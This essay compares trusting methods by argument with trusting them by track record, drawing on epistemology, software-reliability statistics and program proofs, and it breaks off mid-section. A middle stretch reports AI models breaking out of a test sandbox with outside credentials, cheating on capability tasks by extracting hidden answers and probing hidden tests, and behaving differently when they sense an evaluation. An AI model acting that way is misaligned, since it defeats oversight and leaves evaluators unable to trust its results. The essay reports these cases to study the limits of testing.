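# Trusting a reasoning method by argument instead of track record

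## What is the difference between trusting a method by argument and by track record?

A method of reasoning is any repeatable way of getting from inputs to conclusions. Examples include algorithms, trained neural networks, rules of inference and laboratory procedures for dating rocks. Trusting a method by track record means relying on it because of its observed successes and failures on cases with known answers. Trusting it by argument means relying on it because you understand why it should work, which in principle requires no observed results. Philosophers, engineers and physicians have long disagreed about how much weight each kind of reason deserves. Machine learning has made the disagreement more pressing because it produces methods that have long track records but that nobody fully understands.

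A routine that sorts lists of numbers has a specification, an exact statement of what it is supposed to do. The output must be in ascending order and must contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. A tester who has never seen the code can run the routine on a million generated lists and check each result against the specification. A reader can instead go through the code line by line. Suppose the routine sorts by insertion, taking the numbers one at a time and sliding each one left past every larger number, the way many people arrange a hand of cards. The first number on its own is in order. If the numbers handled so far are in order, sliding the next one into place keeps them in order, so the whole list is in order once the last number has been handled. The output also contains the same numbers as the input, because the routine only moves them.

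The reader's conclusion covers every finite list, including lists longer than anyone will ever sort. But an argument guarantees its conclusion only if it is sound, meaning that its steps are valid and its premises, the statements it takes as given, are true. This argument's premises are that the machine executes the code as written and that any two entries compare consistently. Many programming languages have a special value for an undefined number, and every "larger than" test involving that value comes out false. If the list contains one such entry, the argument no longer applies, and the output may be in the wrong order.

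The tester's million successes support a claim about frequency. If the routine failed on three lists in a million, a million independent trials would expose it about 95% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence that failures are rarer than that. But this holds for lists drawn the way the test lists were drawn. The mix of inputs that a method meets in real use is its operating distribution, and it may differ from the mix in the test. Suppose each test list held ten random numbers from a range of billions of billions. Practically no list would contain the same number twice, so a faulty routine that throws away repeats would pass every trial and then fail on the first list of customers' ages. Anyone reading the code would notice the line that throws them away. (The tester has an advantage too: running the routine exercises the actual machine, which the reader merely assumes to work.)

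Someone who only wants to know whether one list was sorted correctly can check that list and ignore the routine. The line-by-line argument supports trusting the method on all inputs that satisfy its premises. Neither the check nor the argument is much evidence about the agent, the person or system that picks the method and applies it, because a programmer with an excellent sorting routine can still run it on the wrong column.

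Epistemologists draw a related distinction between local and global reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, local reliability concerns getting the truth in situations close to the one at hand, while global reliability concerns all or many of a method's uses. A thermometer that goes wrong only near freezing has good global reliability but is a poor guide on a frosty morning. Durán surveys an ongoing dispute over whether an AI system can be an object of trust at all, or whether trust needs some "extra factor". Here, trust just means reliance.

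### Designed and learned methods

The argument about insertion worked because somebody designed the routine, choosing each part for a reason that a reader could recover. The makers of a learned method fix a general architecture and a score, and a training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, keeping the adjustments that improve the score. No individual part needs a purpose that anyone could state.

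In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, drew a matching distinction between judging a system by its outcomes, meaning how well it does when tried, and by its process, meaning whether its structure is right for the task. Programmers judge by process when they expect code to work because they have reasoned about what each function does and how the functions fit together. Archaeologists also judge by process when they date the first stone tools, because they have no list of known ages to check their answers against. They infer the age of the tools from the age of the sediment layer in which the tools lay, and they date the layer using iron-bearing minerals that preserve the polarity of the earth's magnetic field from the time it formed.

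The structure of a learned system can mislead people about what its parts do. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without hard-coded rules, has three networks. One turns observations into an internal state, one maps a state and an action to the next state, and one estimates how good a state is and what to do in it. Training tuned all three together to earn reward and to stay consistent with one another. As Ought points out, the second network therefore need not capture anything a person would recognise as the workings of the game, even though it looks like a model of the game. The argument "this part models the game, that part evaluates positions, so the whole should play well" may have a false first premise, however well MuZero plays.

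Many systems fall between the two. In one of Ought's examples, engineers build a question-answering system from separate networks that write search queries, extract relevant passages and condense long answers. They train most of these networks on human demonstrations, and train only the query-writing network on how highly people rate the final answers. The engineers can justify the division of tasks by argument, but their trust in the query-writing network rests on its track record.

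Ought prefers to judge a system by its process where people can manage it. Some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, produce no outcomes in time to learn from, and a system that optimises a measured outcome may game the measure. Ought concedes that adjusting all the parts of a system together almost always improves any single metric, and that in computer vision and language processing, structured systems lost badly to systems tuned on outcomes. A commenter under Ought's post worried that a system tuned on outcomes alone, when nobody understands how it gets them, may misbehave on inputs unlike its training data.

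### Reliabilism and access internalism

Philosophers have an older version of this debate, about what makes a belief justified. Goldman gave the classic statement of reliabilism in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while those they regard as good, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to truth. So he proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, someone who sees a mountain goat at thirty yards has more justification for believing it is there than someone who glimpses it far off, because eyesight is more reliable at close range.

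On Goldman's account, a person doesn't need to be able to explain why a belief is justified. He describes someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has forgotten it. The belief is still justified, even though the person could not now defend it. Small children and animals can also have justified beliefs, though they have no opinions about where their beliefs come from. Goldman requires reasoning to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that it produces mostly true conclusions when its inputs are true, because no procedure can be expected to reach true conclusions from false premises.

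Access internalists think this leaves out something essential. They hold that whatever justifies a belief must be something to which the believer has a special sort of access, typically by reflection. Feldman and Conee call this view "accessibilism" in *Internalism Defended*. The best-known case for it is Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* discusses at length. Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone has such a power. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour judges that Norman has no justification for this belief. Internalists also ask about a person who has exactly the inner life of an ordinary observer but is systematically deceived by a demon. Her methods constantly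 fail in her world, yet she still seems just as reasonable as the ordinary observer.

Some reliabilists accept that Norman is justified, and they have other examples in which their view is more intuitive. Amia Srinivasan describes a young woman of Arab descent who leaves a pleasant dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs. She is right, and she has picked up on subtle cues, but she cannot say what they were. Many people want to call that knowledge. Other reliabilists also require some internal condition, which Norman may fail. Goldman accepted that reasons can at least take justification away. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that his memories of being seven are fabrications. Jones continues to trust the memories, which are genuine. Goldman still counts the beliefs as unjustified, because Jones ignored evidence that he had and should have used.

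The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) says internalism captures the ordinary thought that to be justified is to have good reasons. It also records the objections that having accessible reasons does not ensure a real connection to truth, and that nobody has given a workable account of the access required.

This dispute is distinct from the choice between argument and track record. A tester who has counted a million successes has a reason she can state, so an access internalist can accept a track record. Norman's problem is that he has neither a count of successes nor an argument. Goldman's condition gives little help to someone deciding whether to adopt a method, because that person is still trying to find out whether the method is reliable.

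### Computations that nobody can follow

Computer simulation made the philosophers' question practical. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take those elements to be the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to someone who cannot reach and check them all in the time available. Someone who knows how a processor works and writes a tiny machine-code program to print a greeting can justify every step, but nobody can do this for a large simulation. Durán notes in a later paper that mathematicians often get their justification by surveying their proofs, whereas Humphreys held that no human can survey the computation behind a simulation's output.

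If justification required such a survey, scientists would have no business believing their simulations. Durán and Formanek drop the requirement. Under their computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result when it comes from a reliable simulation, and evidence of reliability can come from four places:

- verification and validation, which compare the program with the mathematical model it should solve and its results with measurements of the world;
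- robustness analysis, which looks for results that survive changes to the structure of the model;
- the history of earlier implementations, failures included;
- expert knowledge, which they rate as rather weak on its own.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole subpopulations with travel between them. The two agreed closely on the timing of the epidemic but differed by 5 to 10% on the share of the population affected. The modellers attributed that gap to the coarser simulation's assumption that people mix evenly.

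Durán and Formanek require more than a count of successes. Traditional reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable in fact, but they say that a scientist who relies on a checking procedure must also give a reason for thinking it reliable. For example, if a simulation of segregation between neighbourhoods starts from a supposedly random arrangement of households, and the random-number generator is faulty, its results deserve no trust, even if the rest of the program is perfect. They admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. Using a method to establish its own reliability would end the chain, but would involve what philosophers call epistemic circularity. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a follow-up to their paper, argues similarly that people answerable for a system whose errors could have moral or legal consequences cannot simply assume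 that its results are correct. Durán has since extended computational reliabilism beyond simulations, as an alternative to transparency, which means looking for the justification inside the algorithm.

In medicine, the case for preferring accuracy to explanation starts from a contrast with structural engineering. Engineers can explain their decisions because they know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge stands, whereas physicians often lack comparable knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century, and lithium for mood for half a century, without knowing how either worked. Sometimes patients were harmed because physicians relied on a false explanation. Surgeons favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. If medical theories are this unreliable,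 a hospital that rejects a more accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses it could have made and gain little in return. Defenders of this view want careful trials of the system on the specific decision it will inform, and want it used only for that decision.

Their critics reply that accuracy on test cases doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. A doctor has to interpret the output and a patient has to accept it, so a somewhat less accurate system that they can follow may do more good. A success rate also doesn't show which errors a system makes. A face-matching program might nearly always pick out the right suspect, but a single misidentification could be grave enough to make people stop trusting it.

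Both sides have to account for a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals, but rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the general population. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. The defence of the network is that it correctly estimated the risk of death given the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use that estimate to decide who needs treatment. That seems right, but it took some knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to work out that the track record was for predicting risk under the usual treatment.

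### Where the two kinds of trust mix

A track record always needs this sort of interpretation, because counting past cases does not settle which future cases resemble them. Goldman admits that people mostly "simply assume" that the observed frequency of truth will carry over to the long run and to similar situations. He also saw that the frequency depends on how one describes the method. A description as narrow as "this routine on this list this morning" covers a single use, so the success rate is either 0 or 100%. If the method is described only as "software", the rate gives almost no information about sorting. Goldman had no precise rule for choosing between descriptions. Whoever picks one needs a reason to think that the details it leaves out make no difference, and that reason is an argument, with premises that can be false. The tester with the million lists, for example, was in effect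 assuming that repeated numbers make no difference.

Arguments also depend on observation. The polarity of a sediment layer can give its age only when combined with a timetable of past reversals of Earth's magnetic field. Geologists built that timetable by dating volcanic rocks, using rates of radioactive decay that physicists had measured. Someone also had to examine the ground and judge that the tools had not moved down from a younger layer. Even the reader of the sorting code assumes that the processor compares two numbers correctly. Very few such readers have studied the circuit, and they rely on it because similar processors have compared numbers correctly for years.

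## When can testing not settle whether a method is reliable?

A run of clean tests, like the million correctly sorted lists, supports a claim about how rare failures are. Suppose a method fails with probability p on each use, regardless of earlier results. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the method passes a single test 99.9% of the time, so one pass is almost no evidence of greater reliability. But 0.999 to the power 4,603 is just under 0.01, so a method that fails at least once in a thousand uses on average has less than a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row. After such a run, statisticians call one in a thousand a 99% upper bound on p. For small p, establishing a 99% upper bound of p takes about 4.6/p clean tests, so showing that failures are ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests.

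The figure of 4,603 comes from discussions about assessing the protection software of a real nuclear reactor. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software, which had to shut the reactor down whenever sensor readings required it. The regulator's licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, but the utility company volunteered to show statistically that the software would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The company owned a simulator that could generate realistic demands and planned to run 5,000 of them without a failure.

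If the software failed on a test demand, the engineers could, on purely statistical grounds, leave the fault in place and continue testing, because one failure in 6,636 demands supports the same 99% bound as the original failure-free test. But no regulator would license a reactor with a known fault, so they would have to repair it and test again. Repeating the original test would ignore both the earlier successes and the failure. Littlewood and Wright calculate that, for someone with no prior opinion of the software, a failure on the 1,000th demand should lengthen the next test to 5,635 failure-free demands, while a failure on the 4,602nd should shorten it to 2,033. Both calculations assume that the repair introduces no new fault.

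### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of separate trials. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and a 99% bound again requires λt to be about 4.6. Aviation authorities require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that claim by testing alone, engineers would need about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years. The requirement is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in thirty years.

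In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar impasse in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long engineers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though budgets rarely allow more than ten. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process test inputs quickly. For example, a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per test. The exception does not cover flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

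Engineers had hoped for shortcuts, such as repairing each fault as it appeared, plotting how the failure rate fell, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program and found that, even if the trend held perfectly, the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

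The other shortcut was redundancy, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, then two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. A modest amount of testing then seems to show that the system is extremely reliable, but that conclusion rests mostly on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much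 more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian reasoning to work out how testing should change an observer's confidence in a program. Someone who starts with no opinion of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing. An observer needs much less testing only if they start out very confident. For example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe the program will achieve that before the test begins. The test then adds very little, and the observer needs some other reason for the belief.

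Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence of reliability in the record of the development process. If a company's way of building software has produced an ultra-reliable product n times out of n, then with no prior opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance. Combining several kinds of evidence helps somewhat, but not by the orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who built an ultra-reliable system would not know it was ultra-reliable until it had been used a very great deal.

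Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held. Cheap, fast computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. If an oracle wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, running more tests will not reveal the error. Reliability requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a universal limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system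 and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They said that if they rewrote the earlier paper, they would put more weight on confidence in claims, including the "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no relevant fault.

### Failures of fit

Everything so far holds even if the tests resemble real use, but often they do not. The reliability of an operating system, for instance, varies greatly from one site to another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another. The better remedy is to make the tests more like real use. OpenAI has tried this by simulating how people will use a new model. According to the company's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulation was useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It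 gave better estimates than the previous production figures in 8 of 11 comparisons, and better estimates than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons.

A track record also applies to only one version of a system. Anthropic ran several of its Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline is welcome, but the rate for Mythos 5 was more than twelve times the rate for Mythos 5.2, so it would have been a poor prediction of the later model's behaviour. The counts alone also give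 no assurance that the rate will fall again in the next version.

When the first failure would be a catastrophe, people cannot build a record in real use without running the risk that the record is supposed to measure. Software that arms nuclear warheads is an example. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, someone who starts with no opinion of the system and sees it run for a year without failing should give it an even chance of failing within the next year. The sensible course is to test in a simulator, as the reactor company proposed, because failures there hurt nobody. The engineers then need an argument that the simulator resembles the reactor in every respect that matters.

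Some outcomes, such as the results of forecasts made decades ahead, arrive too late to be useful. By the time anyone can score a thirty-year forecast, forecasters may well have abandoned the method that produced it. A hundred such forecasts may also provide less evidence than a hundred independent tests, because a single war or invention can make them all wrong at once. People can score the same forecasters on questions that resolve within a year, but they then have to assume that skill at one-year forecasts carries over to thirty-year forecasts.

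In much of philosophy, we never observe an outcome that shows whether a method's answer was right. For example, nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions to check a method against. A philosopher can check whether the method agrees with most people's considered judgments, which is informative if those judgments are mostly right, but that is often in dispute.

Selection causes trouble even when right answers are plentiful. Take a hundred candidate systems, each of which really does fail once in a thousand uses, and put each through the 4,603-demand test. Each has about a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A developer who then reports only the winner's clean run will appear to have shown something that is false. The same thing happens, as Littlewood and Wright point out, if a company keeps resubmitting one faulty system: eventually it will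 pass, whatever its true failure rate. The cure is a fresh test after the choice, one that played no part in making it. Training a neural network is itself a form of selection, on a vast scale, which is why developers hold back test data. (Theorems called generalisation bounds limit how far the training results can flatter a model, but they have premises of their own.)

### What counts as a success

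A sorting routine's specification determines whether each output is right, but people testing an AI system on a long task may have to decide for themselves what counts as a success or failure.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR summarises such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

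METR normally scores cheating as failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

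| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement. How to score an attempt that ended in cheating depends on what one wants to know. An exploit is a failure for a customer who asked for working software, but someone worried about what the model can achieve when it ignores the rules might reasonably count it as a success. Such an attempt also gives little indication of whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

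### Systems that can recognise a test

Testing may not settle whether a method is reliable if the system using it behaves differently when tested. Recent language models sometimes do this when they detect signs of a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

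Anthropic has followed the problem through 2026 in its system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. In May it reported some "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though the effects on behaviour appeared modest. In June it reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 and added that the model did not always verbalise this awareness, so reading its stated reasoning would miss some cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models.

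Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the newest models in the series, are one underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites further figures from the system card. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of its behavioural audit, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that an internal sign of test awareness was connected to a concrete choice. This was the case in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little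 or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know how to adjust the results.

A small independent experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, sometimes adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

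A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the study compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with roughly similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. The models stated in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

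Success apparently depended on what the model took the test to be about. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly identified the test as one of respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs. In those runs, it presumably treated the genuine warning as an attack. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, if the error can go in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it by lowering every score.

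More realistic tests may help. In OpenAI's simulation of deployment, models showed evaluation awareness at rates close to those in real use, while the rates in traditional evaluations did not match real use. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that newer models more easily notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, so they may detect a simulation that an earlier generation took to be real.

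In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and shared it. If future models showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders could not rule this out by testing a finished model before release; they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Testing also has a theoretical limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant certain flaws that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

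### The case for testing

People who favour testing can accept all of this and reply that most uses don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Only 459 tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a method fails at most once in a hundred uses, and a small team could run them in an afternoon if it had a reliable way to mark the answers. Littlewood and Strigini, though pessimistic about extreme requirements, say that engineers can often predict modest levels of reliability accurately from tests that represent real use, and can tell when to trust those predictions. Modest reliability may also be a large improvement on what people have now. They give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons fail fairly often.

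Engineers can also design a system so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. The reactor software was allowed to fail as often as once in a thousand demands because there were other defences, notably a simple backup system that used no software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can feasibly demonstrate that rate, since it takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

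At these levels a track record is usually the strongest evidence available, because the tests exercise the whole system, including the parts that someone making an argument would take for granted. The arguments have often been weak. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that software engineering was full of strong claims for particular development methods, with little evidence for them. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties of programs turned out to be false.

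This reply works well for the reactor, where both sides accepted that the simulator's demands were representative and that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. It works less well for a language model that behaves differently when it detects a test. For such a model, 459 clean tests support a claim about how it behaves in tests, and 4,603 would only make that claim more precise.

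## What does a proof about a designed method leave unproved?

A proof about a program, like the line-by-line argument about the sorting routine, does not depend on how the program behaves during testing. Binary search, a way of finding a number in a sorted list, has a well-documented failure and a proof that takes a few minutes to follow, whereas proofs about large programs can run to a hundred thousand lines.

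### Binary search

The specification requires a routine that takes a list of numbers in ascending order and a number to look for, and either returns a position where that number appears or reports that it appears nowhere. The routine keeps two markers, low and high, which start at the first and last positions. It looks at the entry midway between them. If the entry is too small, low moves to the position just after it, and if the entry is too large, high moves to the position just before it. The routine repeats this until it finds the number or the markers cross. Searching a list of a billion entries takes about thirty looks.

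The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the search. Here the invariant is that if the number is in the list, it lies between the two markers or on one of them. This is true at the start because the markers enclose the whole list. Suppose it is still true at a later step and the middle entry is too small. The list is in ascending order, so everything before the middle is also too small. The number must therefore come after the middle if it is in the list, and moving low there keeps the invariant true. The same reasoning applies to moving high when the middle entry is too large.

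The search must also end. The middle position always lies between the markers, so each unsuccessful look removes at least one position from the range. Once the markers cross, no positions are left, so by the invariant the number is not in the list.

Programmers find binary search surprisingly hard to write correctly. Jon Bentley, in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, dated the first published version to 1946 and the first correct one to 1962. He gave his own version, proved it correct and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that Bentley's program had a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

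The bug is in the line that finds the middle by adding the two markers and halving the sum. Java's ordinary 32-bit integers can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion entries, numbered from 0, and the number sought is near the end. The markers start at 0 and 1,499,999,999, so the routine checks position 749,999,999, finds the entry too small, and moves the low marker to 750,000,000. The next sum is 2,249,999,999, which is too large to store. The machine stores −2,044,967,297 instead, halves it, and tries to read the entry at a position around minus one billion. Java stops with an error, while in C the results are unpredictable.

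Every step of the proof is valid for the integers of ordinary mathematics. But the proof assumes that the machine's addition is ordinary addition, which is false when a sum overflows, and then the claim that the middle always lies between the markers can fail. This did no harm when Bentley wrote, because the sum can overflow only if the list has at least 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, and nobody had lists that long. By 2006, lists that long were common at Google.

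The simplest repair is to halve the distance between the markers and add it to low, which never produces a number larger than high. For C, Bloch suggested a different repair, which turned out to depend on the result of an overflowing addition that the C standard leaves undefined. An engineer at Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch corrected the line in 2008, adding with a wink that "we know that the program is correct". (The corrected line, as printed, has one closing bracket too many, though any compiler would catch that.)

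Bloch concludes that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. But ordinary tests would not have found this bug in the 1980s. A more careful proof would have, because anyone trying to prove the routine correct for 32-bit arithmetic could not have proved the step that calculates the midpoint.

### What a valid proof takes for granted

Even when a proof is valid and its premises about the machine are true, the specification may not match what people wanted. Suppose someone requires only that a sorting routine's output be in ascending order, and forgets to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof is one line long. Checking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the proof is valid.

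The system that is running may also differ from the one the proof describes. People usually prove theorems about source code, or about an abstract description of it, whereas the processor runs instructions that a compiler produced from the source. Someone may also have installed a different version from the one the proof covers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on AI and formal proof, Ammann points out that people who receive a proof from another organisation need a reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

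### The dispute over program proofs

In 1979, when few programs had been proved correct, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never do for software what they do for mathematics. On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose mistakes. But hardly anyone will want to read the long, dull proof that a particular program meets its specification. Real programs also have complicated specifications and change constantly, and a small change can have large effects, so a proof about last month's version may be worth little.

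In a blunter earlier version of the paper, De Millo and colleagues wrote that program verification, as many computer scientists then understood it, was "bound to fail" in its primary purpose. They opened that version with a passage from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, in which a sceptic asks how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches a vague intuitive one. The incomplete sorting specification raises the same problem, which formal proof cannot solve because the intuitive definition is not formal.

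Leslie Lamport, who replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. He complained that it offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them. The argument has not entirely ended. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, describes how the editor of a collection of classic computer science papers passed on a colleague's objection to the paper's "polemical overreach".

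Part of the 1979 argument is weaker now that a proof checker, a small program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows the rules, can check long proofs that people don't want to read. Bentley's proof also casts doubt on the idea that social scrutiny makes proofs trustworthy. It was short and appeared in a well-known textbook, yet the flaw went unreported for two decades. Readers looking for a bad step would not have found one, and they probably shared its false premise. But De Millo and colleagues were right that specifications are a problem, and a proof checker doesn't help with that.

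James Fetzer's more philosophical objection, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), was that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when someone runs it. He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object, from a program that causes a physical machine to do things. People can prove theorems about abstract objects, but what a physical machine will do is an empirical matter, so evidence about it is always inductive.

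Fetzer's article provoked angry letters. Defenders of verification replied that they had never claimed to prove theorems about physical hardware, and that his point applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge. An engineer's equations describe an idealised beam, but they still give excellent reason to expect the bridge to stand. This reply seems right, and it leaves Fetzer's distinction intact. Computer scientists can replace ideal integers with 32-bit ones, then prove that the compiler preserves the program's meaning, then model the processor. Each extension proves something that was previously assumed, but somebody always has to examine the lowest layer by other means. How much that matters in practice depends on how often the remaining premises are false, which people can count.

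### Proved systems under test

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) counted faults in compilers using Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. Each program ends by combining its variables into a single number and printing it. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If two numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which.

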